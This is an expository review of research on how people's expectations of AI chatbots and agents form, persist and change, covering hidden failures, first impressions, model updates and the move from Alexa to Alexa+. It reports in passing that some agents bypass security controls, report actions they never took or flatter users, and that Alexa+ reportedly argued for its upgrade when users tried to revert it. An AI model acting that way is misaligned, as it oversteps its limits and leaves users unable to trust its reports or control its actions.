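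The bias can appear even when avoidance is only partial. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. Results vary at random around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average +1, the next ten bring the learner's expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more result follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones affect the final average more. Overall, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end up below zero.

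Those learners simply take averages, but learners who use Bayes' rule have the problem too. Assuming that results and prior beliefs both follow a normal distribution, Denrell proves that although Bayesian learners are right on average, most will end up with too low an estimate if they try things more when their first impression is good. Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly or remember less reliably, because they then go back to things that once disappointed them. However, they also persist longer with things that really are bad.

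### Which mistakes survive with agents

The hot stove effect depends on what a failure costs. In general, a person should try an AI if her estimate of its success rate exceeds

cost of a failure / (cost of a failure + gain from a success)

If a good chatbot answer saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes one, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a good answer is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Even users who distrust chatbots therefore have reason to keep asking, and some clearly do. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that errors did not significantly change how much people used AI if they felt that it increased their own agency. One participant said his trust couldn't be broken "because I never had it in the first place". But if an agent saves ten minutes when it books the right flights and wastes 40 when it books the wrong ones, the threshold rises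 to 40/50, or 0.8. People who distrust AI but still use chatbots could therefore avoid agents altogether.

Many workers seem to avoid AI. In a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe, 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done tasks by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite these figures as evidence that employees fail to adjust to better AI. But the figures don't show whether the workers were wrong to avoid the tools, since someone who tried a tool and found it too slow would also do the task by hand.

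However, people don't always choose whether to try an agent. An employer can require it, and a company can add one to a product people already own, as Amazon did when it upgraded its voice assistant to Alexa+. Exposure seems to help. Participants in every field covered by *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) said they grew more positive about AI tools as they encountered them more, especially if their organization had adopted them. Three good results would have been enough for the user in the example, so a free trial might be enough too. Companies gain customers this way, so competition works against expectations that are too low.

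Expectations that are too high should fall as people keep using the product. Qi and Wang mention Klarna, a payments company that said publicly that its AI chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and later brought human workers back. Customers notice when a complaint isn't resolved, so Klarna had plenty of evidence about how well the chatbot worked.

Hidden failures prevent this correction. Suppose a user's chatbot succeeded at nine tasks out of ten, which leads her to estimate an 83% success rate. She then gets an agent that succeeds at only 60% of long jobs. If she notices every failure, her estimate falls to 70% after about 16 jobs and continues toward 60%. If she misses half of the failures, the agent appears to succeed 80% of the time, so her estimate settles at 80%, and further use only makes her more confident in that wrong estimate.

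People may miss a large share of failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures in conversations by the least fluent AI users were invisible, compared with 22.1% for highly fluent users, who push back more and so expose problems. If those shares applied to the agent in the example, the least fluent users would think it succeeded 94% of the time, and highly fluent users would think it succeeded 69% of the time.

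The agent failures that people miss may also be the serious ones. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate how severe some of these failures were and how easy they were to notice. Users generally thought the more severe kinds of failure were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Examples of severe failures that are hard to notice include bypassing security controls and reporting actions that the agent never took. Some raters had never experienced the failure they were rating, so the ratings are partly guesses about what they would notice.

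People may not remember even the failures they notice. When Mittal and colleagues first asked, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Thirteen of the 16 who later rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Participants who had experienced a given failure considered it less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, than those who had not. This appears to be the opposite of the hot stove effect, but Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users. Their sample would have excluded anyone who gave up on agents after one bad experience, and those are the people whose low expectations would persist.

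Even people who use AI in their own work can misjudge its effect. Qi and Wang describe a randomized experiment published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterward they still believed they had saved time. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown may be out of date. The developers' misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had nothing to compare with.

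Supervisors face a related problem. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* mathematically models a person who oversees a machine's high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, so she learns nothing when she decides against the biopsy. Even if she updates her beliefs correctly, she may never decide whether the machine is better than she is, or may wrongly conclude that it is.

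Expectations that are too low can therefore survive among people who avoid agents, and expectations that are too high can survive among people who use them and miss the failures. Competition should do more to correct the low expectations, because a company profits when a skeptic tries its agent but has little reason to point out failures that its customers overlooked. Expectations that are too high may also do more damage. In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide a limited amount of effort among projects. If they underestimate the AI, output still rises more slowly as the AI improves, but if they overestimate it, they cut their own effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI reduces total output.

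### How a convention flips

One person's change of mind may not be enough to change a user norm. The best-known evidence that a minority can overturn a convention comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners'.

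Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who always typed a different one. Each of the five trials had one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the group and one in which they made up between 25% and 31%. In the groups with the smaller minorities, only 6% of ordinary players, on average, were using the new name by the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, the share of players using it reached between 72% and 100%. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one trial, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

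Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which each player picks the name that has worked best in recent encounters, typically the last dozen or so. By chance, some players meet several confederates close together and switch to the new name. Each switch makes the new name more common, so further switches become more likely. If the minority is too small, the players who switched meet too few others using the new name and go back to the old one. The threshold is higher when players remember more encounters, but in the model it stays well below half the group even when they remember more than 100.

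The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that conventions in this and related studies by Centola typically tipped at 20–30%, and that the threshold is sensitive to how people are connected and how they think. The threshold also depends on the conventions themselves. When language models played a similar naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), it took a larger minority to overturn a name that the models were inclined to favor. In groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the less favored name gave way without any committed minority. If people behave similarly, a norm that suits chatbots but not agents may collapse under little opposition.

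Whether the result transfers to AI depends mostly on whether people need to match one another. The players lost money whenever they didn't match. Someone who checks her agent's work loses nothing if her colleagues don't check theirs, so a committed quarter of the office gives her little reason to change. But the agents in an office might arrange meetings with one another and, by custom, ask their owners before accepting. If a quarter of the staff let their agents accept at once, the others would keep losing the best times, and the custom could change quickly. An AI company could have an even larger effect by changing a default setting for millions of users in one update, whereas Centola and colleagues gave their confederates no more power than the other players.

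The norms most likely to tip are therefore those that gain value as more people follow them, which are also the norms that lock in most firmly in Arthur's model. The two results differ because people in Arthur's model choose once, while the players in the experiment could choose again in every round. Users of agents are more like the players, unless an employer's procedures or a law fixes their choice. But the new name in the experiment was no better than the old one. A committed quarter of an office could just as easily spread a bad habit, such as approving every permission prompt without reading it.

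## Whether a first impression of an AI system survives when the system changes

Users who follow Bayes' rule eventually give up a mistaken first impression if they keep using the system and notice when it fails. Researchers have tested whether real people do the same, usually with one system at a time. They create a first impression by describing the system or controlling when it makes mistakes, then see whether later experience changes that impression. Most of these experiments last less than an hour and few change how good the system is, so they provide much better evidence that first impressions matter than of how long those impressions last.

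### Impressions formed before use

The simplest way to create a first impression of an AI system is to describe it before anyone uses it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that researchers at MIT and Arizona State University did this with 310 people, who each spent about 30 minutes with an AI companion for mental health. The companions were the same in every group, but the researchers told one group that theirs cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Afterward, 88% of the first group believed their companion was caring and 79% of the second thought it was neutral, but only 44% of the third thought it was malicious. The first group also rated its advice higher.

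Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers, thought the warning had mostly prompted people to form their own opinion. If so, half an hour of use was enough for many of them to reject what they had read. But every group received some description, so the experiment can't show how many people would have found the companion caring without one.

Half of each group used a companion built on GPT-3, a language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3. People who believed that the companion cared wrote to it more warmly, which made its replies warmer, and the opposite happened with people who distrusted it. The effect on tone grew as the conversation went on. A first impression can therefore help produce the evidence that confirms it, at least when an AI adapts to its user. Similarly, a manager who expects little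 of an agent might give it a vague instruction, and the poor result would confirm her low opinion.

Descriptions of chatbots still affect what people think of them, even now that chatbots are familiar. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment from November 2024. They assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else, while the other two videos made no difference.

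Nine months later, a second experiment with 604 people produced the same result, and the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. If two years of ChatGPT had fixed people's ideas about what a language model is, a five-minute video should not have shifted them, even on a questionnaire they filled in straight afterward. The nine-month gap between the experiments doesn't show that the effect of one video lasted that long.

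### Anchoring and contrast

A first impression can push later judgments in either direction. In anchoring, the first belief pulls later judgments toward it, so someone who expects a good chatbot thinks she has found one. In contrast, she judges the chatbot by the gap between what she expected and what she got, so a high expectation makes the same performance look worse. If *P* is the system's performance, *E* is what she expected and *J* is her eventual judgment, a simple way to write both effects is

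*J* = *P* + *k*(*E* − *P*)

A positive *k* means anchoring, a negative *k* means contrast, and if *k* is zero her expectation makes no difference.

Both effects appeared in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), in which 140 people each spent about 15 minutes planning a trip with a travel chatbot. Participants either read that the chatbot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler", or read no description. Hidden human workers played the chatbot without knowing which description each participant had read, so its ability did not depend on the description.

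Before using the chatbot, people who had read one of the two more competent descriptions rated its expected usability at 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.41 among those who had read the teenager or toddler description. After use, the first group rated its usability at 3.58 and the second at 4.02. The first group's lead of 0.69 points had become a deficit of 0.44, which puts *k* at about −0.6. Ratings rose in both groups, so on average even the people with high expectations were pleasantly surprised, though less than the others.

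Warmth had the opposite effect. The professional and the toddler sounded warmer than the other two, and people were more willing to cooperate with those chatbots and spent about four minutes longer with them. This is weaker evidence for anchoring, because people's ratings of how warm the chatbot had been did not differ significantly. The task may explain why competence and warmth worked differently. Planning a trip tested the chatbot's competence, but the workers were told to reply neutrally, so people got little evidence about its warmth. If that is the reason, anchoring should last longest where users get the least evidence.

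Contrast helped mainly when the description set the lowest expectations. In a second study, with 120 people, willingness to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 out of 5 when it was described as a toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 when it was described as a young student, a recent graduate or a professional. But people were less interested in trying a chatbot that was described as less competent. When Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 other people only the descriptions, interest averaged 2.95 for the competent ones and 1.50 for the others.

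People used to a mediocre chatbot would underrate an improved version if anchoring dominated, and overrate it if contrast did. Contrast would probably fade sooner, because people will come to expect good results after seeing enough of them.

### Early mistakes

People also form first impressions by using a system. Before ChatGPT existed, several experiments varied when a system made its mistakes but not how many it made. For *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) recruited 116 people. Some had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and others knew little or nothing about insects. Each spent about 20 minutes reviewing 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods that a simulated image classifier had labeled, 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

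The group that trusted the classifier least had training in entomology and saw its errors first. They continued to distrust it when it began to get things right. Participants with the same training who saw the correct labels first trusted it less once the errors began. Novices trusted the classifier in either order, because they often couldn't tell when it was wrong. Early errors therefore reduced trust through the end of the 20-minute session only among people who could recognize them.

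*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart, which gave trust more time to recover. In each session, participants searched for two homes that met a list of requirements and could ask a recommendation system for help. Its advice was either right or wrong for the whole session, and eight groups covered every possible order of good and bad sessions.

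In a three-session study by Tolmeijer and colleagues, people who received good advice only in the first session trusted the system more, on average over the three sessions, than people who received it only in the last. The researchers take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But a good first session can raise all three trust ratings, while a good last session can raise only one, so the average favors early success. Among the groups with two good sessions and one bad one, the order made no significant difference.

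A bad start was also reversible. In the group whose first session was bad and whose next two were good, trust rose in both the second and third sessions. Behavior changed as well. On the final task, about 18 people in this group looked at the system's suggestion and 13 of them submitted it, compared with 16 of about 18 in the group that had received only good advice. With so few people, this gap may be due to chance.

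However, recovery required people to come back, and the researchers paid them a bonus to do so, which would have weakened any hot stove effect. Even with the bonus, when the advice was always wrong, the share of people who looked at the suggestions fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last.

### Trust in a language model's record

Language models make mistakes harder to recognize, because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students discuss five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, in conversations averaging 1.2 minutes. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed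 with the student and was right in about half the cases.

The assistant changed the minds of 95% of students after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after four wrong answers out of four. The last figure is high partly because the researchers chose a fifth question that each student felt unsure about. Still, the students had clearly learned something about the assistant in a few minutes.

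When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 students. An assistant with a mixed record succeeded 71% of the time. A good first impression therefore survived the assistant's first wrong answer, but the experiment ended there, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers it would have taken to destroy that trust.

People seem to revise their trust in an assistant only if they learn the right answers. In Jones and colleagues' main comparison, people who were told the right answers followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

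Reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect trust that people brought from other chatbots, but language models may also argue better. Researchers could once treat an AI adviser as new to every participant, but they now recruit people who already have a view of it.

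### Updates that make a system better

An update that improves a system can still hurt its users if it changes which mistakes the system makes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers labeled 150 objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each object. Workers earned 4 cents when they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents when they accepted a wrong one. They could instead choose a check that was always right but earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on a recognizable kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to trust it. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

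Suppose a worker has learned that Marvin is wrong about blue squares and right about everything else. Out of 100 objects, she accepts the 80 correct recommendations, checks the 20 blue squares herself and earns $3.20. After the update, Marvin makes only 15 errors, none of them on blue squares. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20, even though Marvin is now more accurate. If all 15 errors had been on blue squares, she would still have earned $3.20.

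The workers' results followed this pattern. An update that introduced new errors left them worse off than no update, whereas one that only removed old errors helped them. The damage was temporary, as workers learned where the new Marvin failed and their performance stabilized again within the remaining 75 rounds. They saw the result of every decision immediately, but users of an agent often don't.

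Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

The update in the worked example has a *C* of 65/80, or 0.81. The paper also reports results for simple models that predict deaths in hospital, repeat offenses and loan defaults, trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets produced better models in every case, but *C* ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new model gets wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right. A jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is an extreme update, but the results show that developers who aim only for accuracy can make a user's mental model obsolete without noticing.

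People who keep their old habits can also miss part of an improvement. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person made at least ten attempts, in a median time of 22 minutes. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture. But running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

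A user who kept her old prompts after such an upgrade would therefore miss about half of the benefit. Software could not easily make up for this, because when GPT-4 rewrote a third group's prompts for DALL-E 3 without telling them, 58% of the gain disappeared. People adapted to DALL-E 3 quickly, by trial and error, without knowing which generator they were using. But each person used only one generator, so nobody had to give up habits formed with another one first.

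### Repairing trust after a mistake

A company can also try to influence how people interpret a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry had corrected it and 4.76 when the web page had.

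Sen and Lee found that a chatbot kept more credibility when it corrected its own error than under the alternatives. They conclude that self-correction leaves credibility undamaged, but their evidence doesn't rule out some damage, because they measured trust only at the end and every participant had seen an error. Their finding is also of little use against hidden failures, since a chatbot can't correct a mistake it hasn't detected.

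A friendly manner also helps a chatbot keep users' trust after bad results. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and decided how much to invest on a chatbot's advice. A hidden person played the chatbot, which addressed some students as "friend" and others as "master". The researchers had arranged for investments to lose money in rounds four and six. Students with the friendly chatbot invested more, and their investments stayed steadier after the losses. The losses were the same for both groups, so friendliness made trust less sensitive to results. This helps after an isolated mistake, but it also makes users slower to lower their trust when a system has become worse.

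In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), users broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but the study tested a single apology and did not follow trust over time. Words seem insufficient after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which robots kept making mistakes, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation restored trust to its earlier level. However, Sen and Lee cite a study in which evidence that a system had improved raised trust above its starting level. This gives some support to the view that better agents will overcome a bad start, as long as people can see the improvement.

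### How long the effects last

Tolmeijer and colleagues' five-day experiment ran much longer than the others. Evidence over longer periods comes from studies of people using real products. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) surveyed 27 young adults from Sweden and Norway three times over four weeks in 2024, as they used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. People who approached it as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, whereas those who saw it as a social chatbot were more forgiving. Trust changed over time, as some people grew more comfortable and found new uses for My AI while others became more critical of its accuracy and advertising. Because participants chose how to approach the chatbot, the study can't isolate the effect of a first impression.

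Real users may also learn more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people tend to react too little to both an AI's successes and its failures. If so, correcting a mistaken impression would take more than the 46 tasks in the earlier calculation, but the impression would still fade.

The results with Marvin and GPT-4.5 suggest that feedback is the factor that most clearly shortens how long a first impression lasts. No experiment has followed the same people for months while a system's abilities changed, so it is unknown how long an impression would last with the patchy feedback of ordinary use.

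Knowing that a system has changed also helps people revise their impressions of it. Hidden updates can leave mental models out of date for longer, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), and users who know about an update may assume that the latest version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling users about an update can help trust recover after a failure. An announcement therefore seems to weaken a bad impression more reliably than a good one.

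Chat records suggest that a new model can also disrupt users' habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared how 246 people wrote to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. By their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into much the same phrasing each time, but when they moved to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a typical new user's. These people knowingly chose to try the new model, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment. Users have much less reason to change how they write when a company adds an agent's abilities to a familiar chat window without telling them.

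## What voice assistants and earlier computers left behind

Voice assistants offer a much longer record than any of these experiments. Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa followed a few years later, so some people had been talking to a machine for a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Amazon has since put far more capable Alexa software on many of the same devices, which is about as close as any product has come to the move from chatbots to agents. Desktop computers provide an even older case. Researchers have run the same experiment on politeness toward them twice, about 30 years apart.

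### How Siri's users lowered their demands

Many people expected voice assistants to be somewhat human before they had spoken to one. *Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Sheehan and Ammari, 2025) cites work by Humphry and Chesher that traces this expectation to decades of films and books about talking machines. Manufacturers then gave their assistants names, voices and personalities that would seem reassuring at home.

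For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants between November 2014 and February 2015. Nearly all were British, and most used Siri. Thirteen had started by playing with the assistant, for example by looking for jokes that its developers had hidden. Luger and Sellen think the jokes drew people in but also suggested an understanding that the assistant lacked. One user, Denise, was surprised that Siri "nailed the jokes" when it struggled with her other requests.

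Users typically began with ordinary sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then dropped words until the assistant understood. If it failed at an important task several times, usually between two and six, they made up their minds about it. One woman remembered thinking, "No, you're always going to be rubbish." Another user tried several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets and never asked again. Users mostly kept to weather, reminders, alarms and other simple requests.

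Under the Bayesian rule and 0.5 threshold from the earlier examples, giving up after two to six failures is fairly patient. Someone who starts from a uniform prior drops to 1/3 after a single failure and should stop there. Someone who starts with an estimate of 5/6, as if she had already seen four successes and no failures, takes four failures to drop to 0.5, so high hopes gave the assistants only a few extra chances.

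In Luger and Sellen's study, the people who knew least about technology expected the most from voice assistants. When a task failed, they were also more likely to decide that the assistant couldn't learn, and they experimented less afterward. Technically knowledgeable users expected less, forgave more and tried other wordings. Two users who had a strong reason to make the assistant work researched and tested what it could do; one of them had bought an iPhone to try Siri with his healthcare clients. The study recruited only people who called themselves regular users, so it excluded anyone who had given up entirely.

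Users changed how they spoke to the assistant more than what they believed about it. They learned to use keywords, yet some still heard wit or sarcasm in its replies. People can evidently update part of their mental model of a system while keeping another part despite repeated evidence against it.

Their checking also varied with the task. After an assistant had set enough alarms correctly, people accepted its spoken confirmation, unless the alarm was important. But all 14 users wanted to see a complex task on the screen, and even the two most committed users wouldn't let Siri send a message they hadn't seen. Most users wouldn't let it make calls either, because they feared it would ring the wrong person. These users could see or hear most failures immediately, whereas a chatbot's false answer may look exactly like a true one. They therefore had better evidence than most chatbot users about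 when to check.

### Why a speaker hides its new abilities

Smart speakers brought the assistants into kitchens and living rooms, where people used them for a similarly short list of things. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019) analyzed almost 260,000 logged commands from 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Home devices, and interviewed 19 users. The most common commands were for music, searches and control of connected devices such as lights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also mentions jokes, weather reports, timers and alarms.

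Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven older adults for three weeks and found that some types of use dropped during that time (*Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*).

Treating an assistant as a tool may also make it harder to see it as anything else. Joy and colleagues describe a study in which Xu and Li surveyed 354 voice-assistant users twice. People who used their assistant more for commands and information confided in it less, and later made less small talk with it. Social use led to more social use. This looks like path dependence in individual users, though people who mainly give commands may have been less interested in conversation to begin with.

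If an update lets a voice assistant book restaurants, a phone app can show a new button, but a smart speaker looks the same as before. Its owner has to hear about the new ability elsewhere or happen to ask for it. Half of the people Luger and Sellen interviewed said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, while others assumed there were very few. Long and Chilton (2023) found four main reasons people didn't use their smart speakers: poor discoverability, a misleading mental model, slow input and output, and the speakers' inability to handle complex tasks.

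The hot stove effect can therefore persist even among people who use a speaker every day. A woman who asks only for music and timers learns only how well the speaker handles those. If she makes ten requests a day and one in a hundred is for something else, she tries something else once every ten days. If an update fixes 30 things she had given up on, she will need 300 days to retry each of them once.

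An empty chat window doesn't show what the chatbot can do either. But chatbot users already ask about a wide range of subjects, so they are more likely to stumble on an improvement, and they can read a long answer about what the system can do. So habits formed with chatbots should be less narrow than those formed with smart speakers.

### When a new product raises hopes again

After years of using voice assistants for timers and weather reports, people might have expected little from the next assistant. In 2024, Joy and colleagues interviewed nine men who had bought or subscribed to one of the first consumer products sold as AI agents. Seven owned the Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device whose maker promised it would learn how people use their apps and then operate those apps itself. Two had bought the Humane AI Pin, a screenless device worn on clothing. All nine had used both an older voice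 assistant and a text chatbot, usually ChatGPT.

Despite that experience, some of them still expected an agent. One thought he could tell the Rabbit to order a pizza and it would do so based on his past orders. The product didn't live up to this, and he was looking forward to a class-action lawsuit. Another buyer recalled that promotional videos and talks had persuaded him. A third had learned to discount such promises, knew "it was all marketing" and wasn't fully disappointed.

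Joy and colleagues argue that companies widened the gap between promise and performance by selling these newer gadgets as proxies that would act for their owners, whereas they had sold smart speakers as helpers. The interviews show that low expectations of one kind of assistant need not carry over to a product sold as another kind. They can't show that most Siri users would have raised their expectations too, because people who pay for a new gadget are unusually hopeful.

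### From Alexa to Alexa+

Amazon kept the Alexa name and most of the devices when it unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, and it released the new assistant gradually to people with early access. Alexa+ runs on large language models, keeps track of a conversation and can act as an agent, for example by ordering takeout, booking a ride or arranging a home repair. A year later, Amazon made it available to all US customers and included it free with Prime. If Alexa's users had been locked into their old habits, they should have kept asking for songs and timers and ignored the new features.

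Alexa+ customers still asked for songs and timers, but according to Amazon they also did much more. Amazon (2026) reported at the general launch that customers were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old version, and that they "continue to rely on Alexa as they always did". In March, Amazon executive Moz Thomas said in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that customers were making three times as many purchases on their devices and using Alexa for recipes five times as much. By October, Amazon (2026) was reporting that hundreds of millions of people used "the new Alexa experiences" and talked to Alexa two to three times more.

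In July 2025, Amazon's head of devices, Panos Panay, told Del Rey that people were also playing more music and using other traditional features more (*Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, 2025). Thomas still ranked music first among the Prime benefits people used through Alexa+.

Some kinds of request can multiply while a household's habits stay largely the same. Suppose a household made 100 requests a week, including 50 for music and two for recipes. If its total doubles and its recipe requests rise fivefold, recipes still make up only 10 of 200 requests, or 5%. Music would make up 25% even if the household asked for no more songs than before. Amazon has published growth multiples but not each category's share of requests, so the most common request may well be the same as in 2019.

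The clearest change is in how people phrase requests. In Mozilla's interviews, Brad complained that his kitchen speaker required "turn the kitchen light off" rather than "turn the light off". In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), the reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink", or remark that the bathroom was damp, and Alexa+ would turn on the right light or fan. He could also give several commands at once. Users could drop the old phrasing without training because Alexa+ didn't require it.

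The same upgrade affected members of the reviewer's household differently. He began talking to his speakers much more often and paused a plan to move his smart home to another system. His five-year-old son, whom the old Alexa had often misunderstood, now got long answers to his questions. But his wife still mainly used their Echo Show, a smart display, as a television.

Habits may also depend on where people use the assistant. Thomas said that most customers on the Alexa website had long conversations about opinions, personal decisions or ideas, whereas Echo owners made more quick, practical requests. A speaker may remind people of what they used to ask it, and a chat page may remind them of ChatGPT. But the difference could also arise because people who seek out a chat page probably want to chat, while a speaker is convenient for playing music while cooking.

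That last possibility matters because a habit is locked in only if a better alternative exists. Del Rey, a Fortune journalist whose family had lost patience with the old Alexa, easily ordered an Uber with the new version, Alexa+, but wondered how often people would do this instead of taking out their phones. He wondered the same after spending four minutes discussing soccer tickets with it. Alexa+ also couldn't book the sushi restaurant he wanted, because the restaurant didn't use OpenTable. Someone who tries these features and goes back to playing music has revised her expectations and found that the old use suits her best.

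### Volunteers, novelty and default settings

Amazon has a commercial interest in these figures, and it doesn't specify what counts as an interaction. Alexa+ holds longer conversations, which could raise the count even if people don't use it more often. But someone who once needed three commands to set the lights, thermostat and blinds now needs one, which would lower the count.

Average use can also rise when most people haven't changed their habits. Suppose every customer made ten requests a day to the old Alexa. If 80% still make ten and the other 20% now make 60, the average has doubled to 20. Judging whether expectations are locked in therefore requires the distribution of changes across customers, or at least the share who have tried anything new.

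Self-selection could explain much of the early growth. Many people in the early-access program had asked to join, and they were probably more eager to experiment than the average owner. In January 2026, Amazon began upgrading some Prime members automatically. If the volunteers had doubled their use, and nine customers were then upgraded automatically for each volunteer without changing their habits, average use would have been only 1.1 times its old level. Amazon's October figure was at least as high as its February one, so volunteers alone are unlikely to account for it. But if Amazon counts only active users, the figure would still overrepresent people who liked the change, because it would exclude anyone who switched back or stopped talking to Alexa.

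Novelty is a weaker explanation for the October figure than for the February one. Thomas said in March that use was still growing each week, although use of a new product normally levels off after its "honeymoon phase". He said this only a month after the general launch, whereas the October figure came eight months after it. But some customers had certainly joined more recently, and a steady supply of newcomers could keep the average up for a while. Amazon could settle this by publishing monthly use for customers who received Alexa+ on the same date.

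Automatic upgrades also avoid the hot stove effect, because someone who has given up on Alexa's answers will notice the change the next time she asks for a song. According to *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026), users who complained on Reddit had often noticed the upgrade because Alexa's voice or behavior was different. Users are therefore more likely to revise their expectations of Alexa+ than of an agent added unannounced to a familiar chat window.

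Ticong found that the Reddit users' main complaint was that Amazon hadn't asked before switching them to Alexa+. Some also reported delays or trouble with simple music requests, and others said the command for returning to the old Alexa didn't work. A few said Alexa+ responded to the command by defending the upgrade. Still, some users considered the new assistant more capable. People can therefore quickly raise their estimate of what an assistant can do without changing their view of what its maker should do. Reddit threads can't show how many customers felt this way, or whether their experience with the old Alexa contributed, since people also object to unrequested changes in other products.

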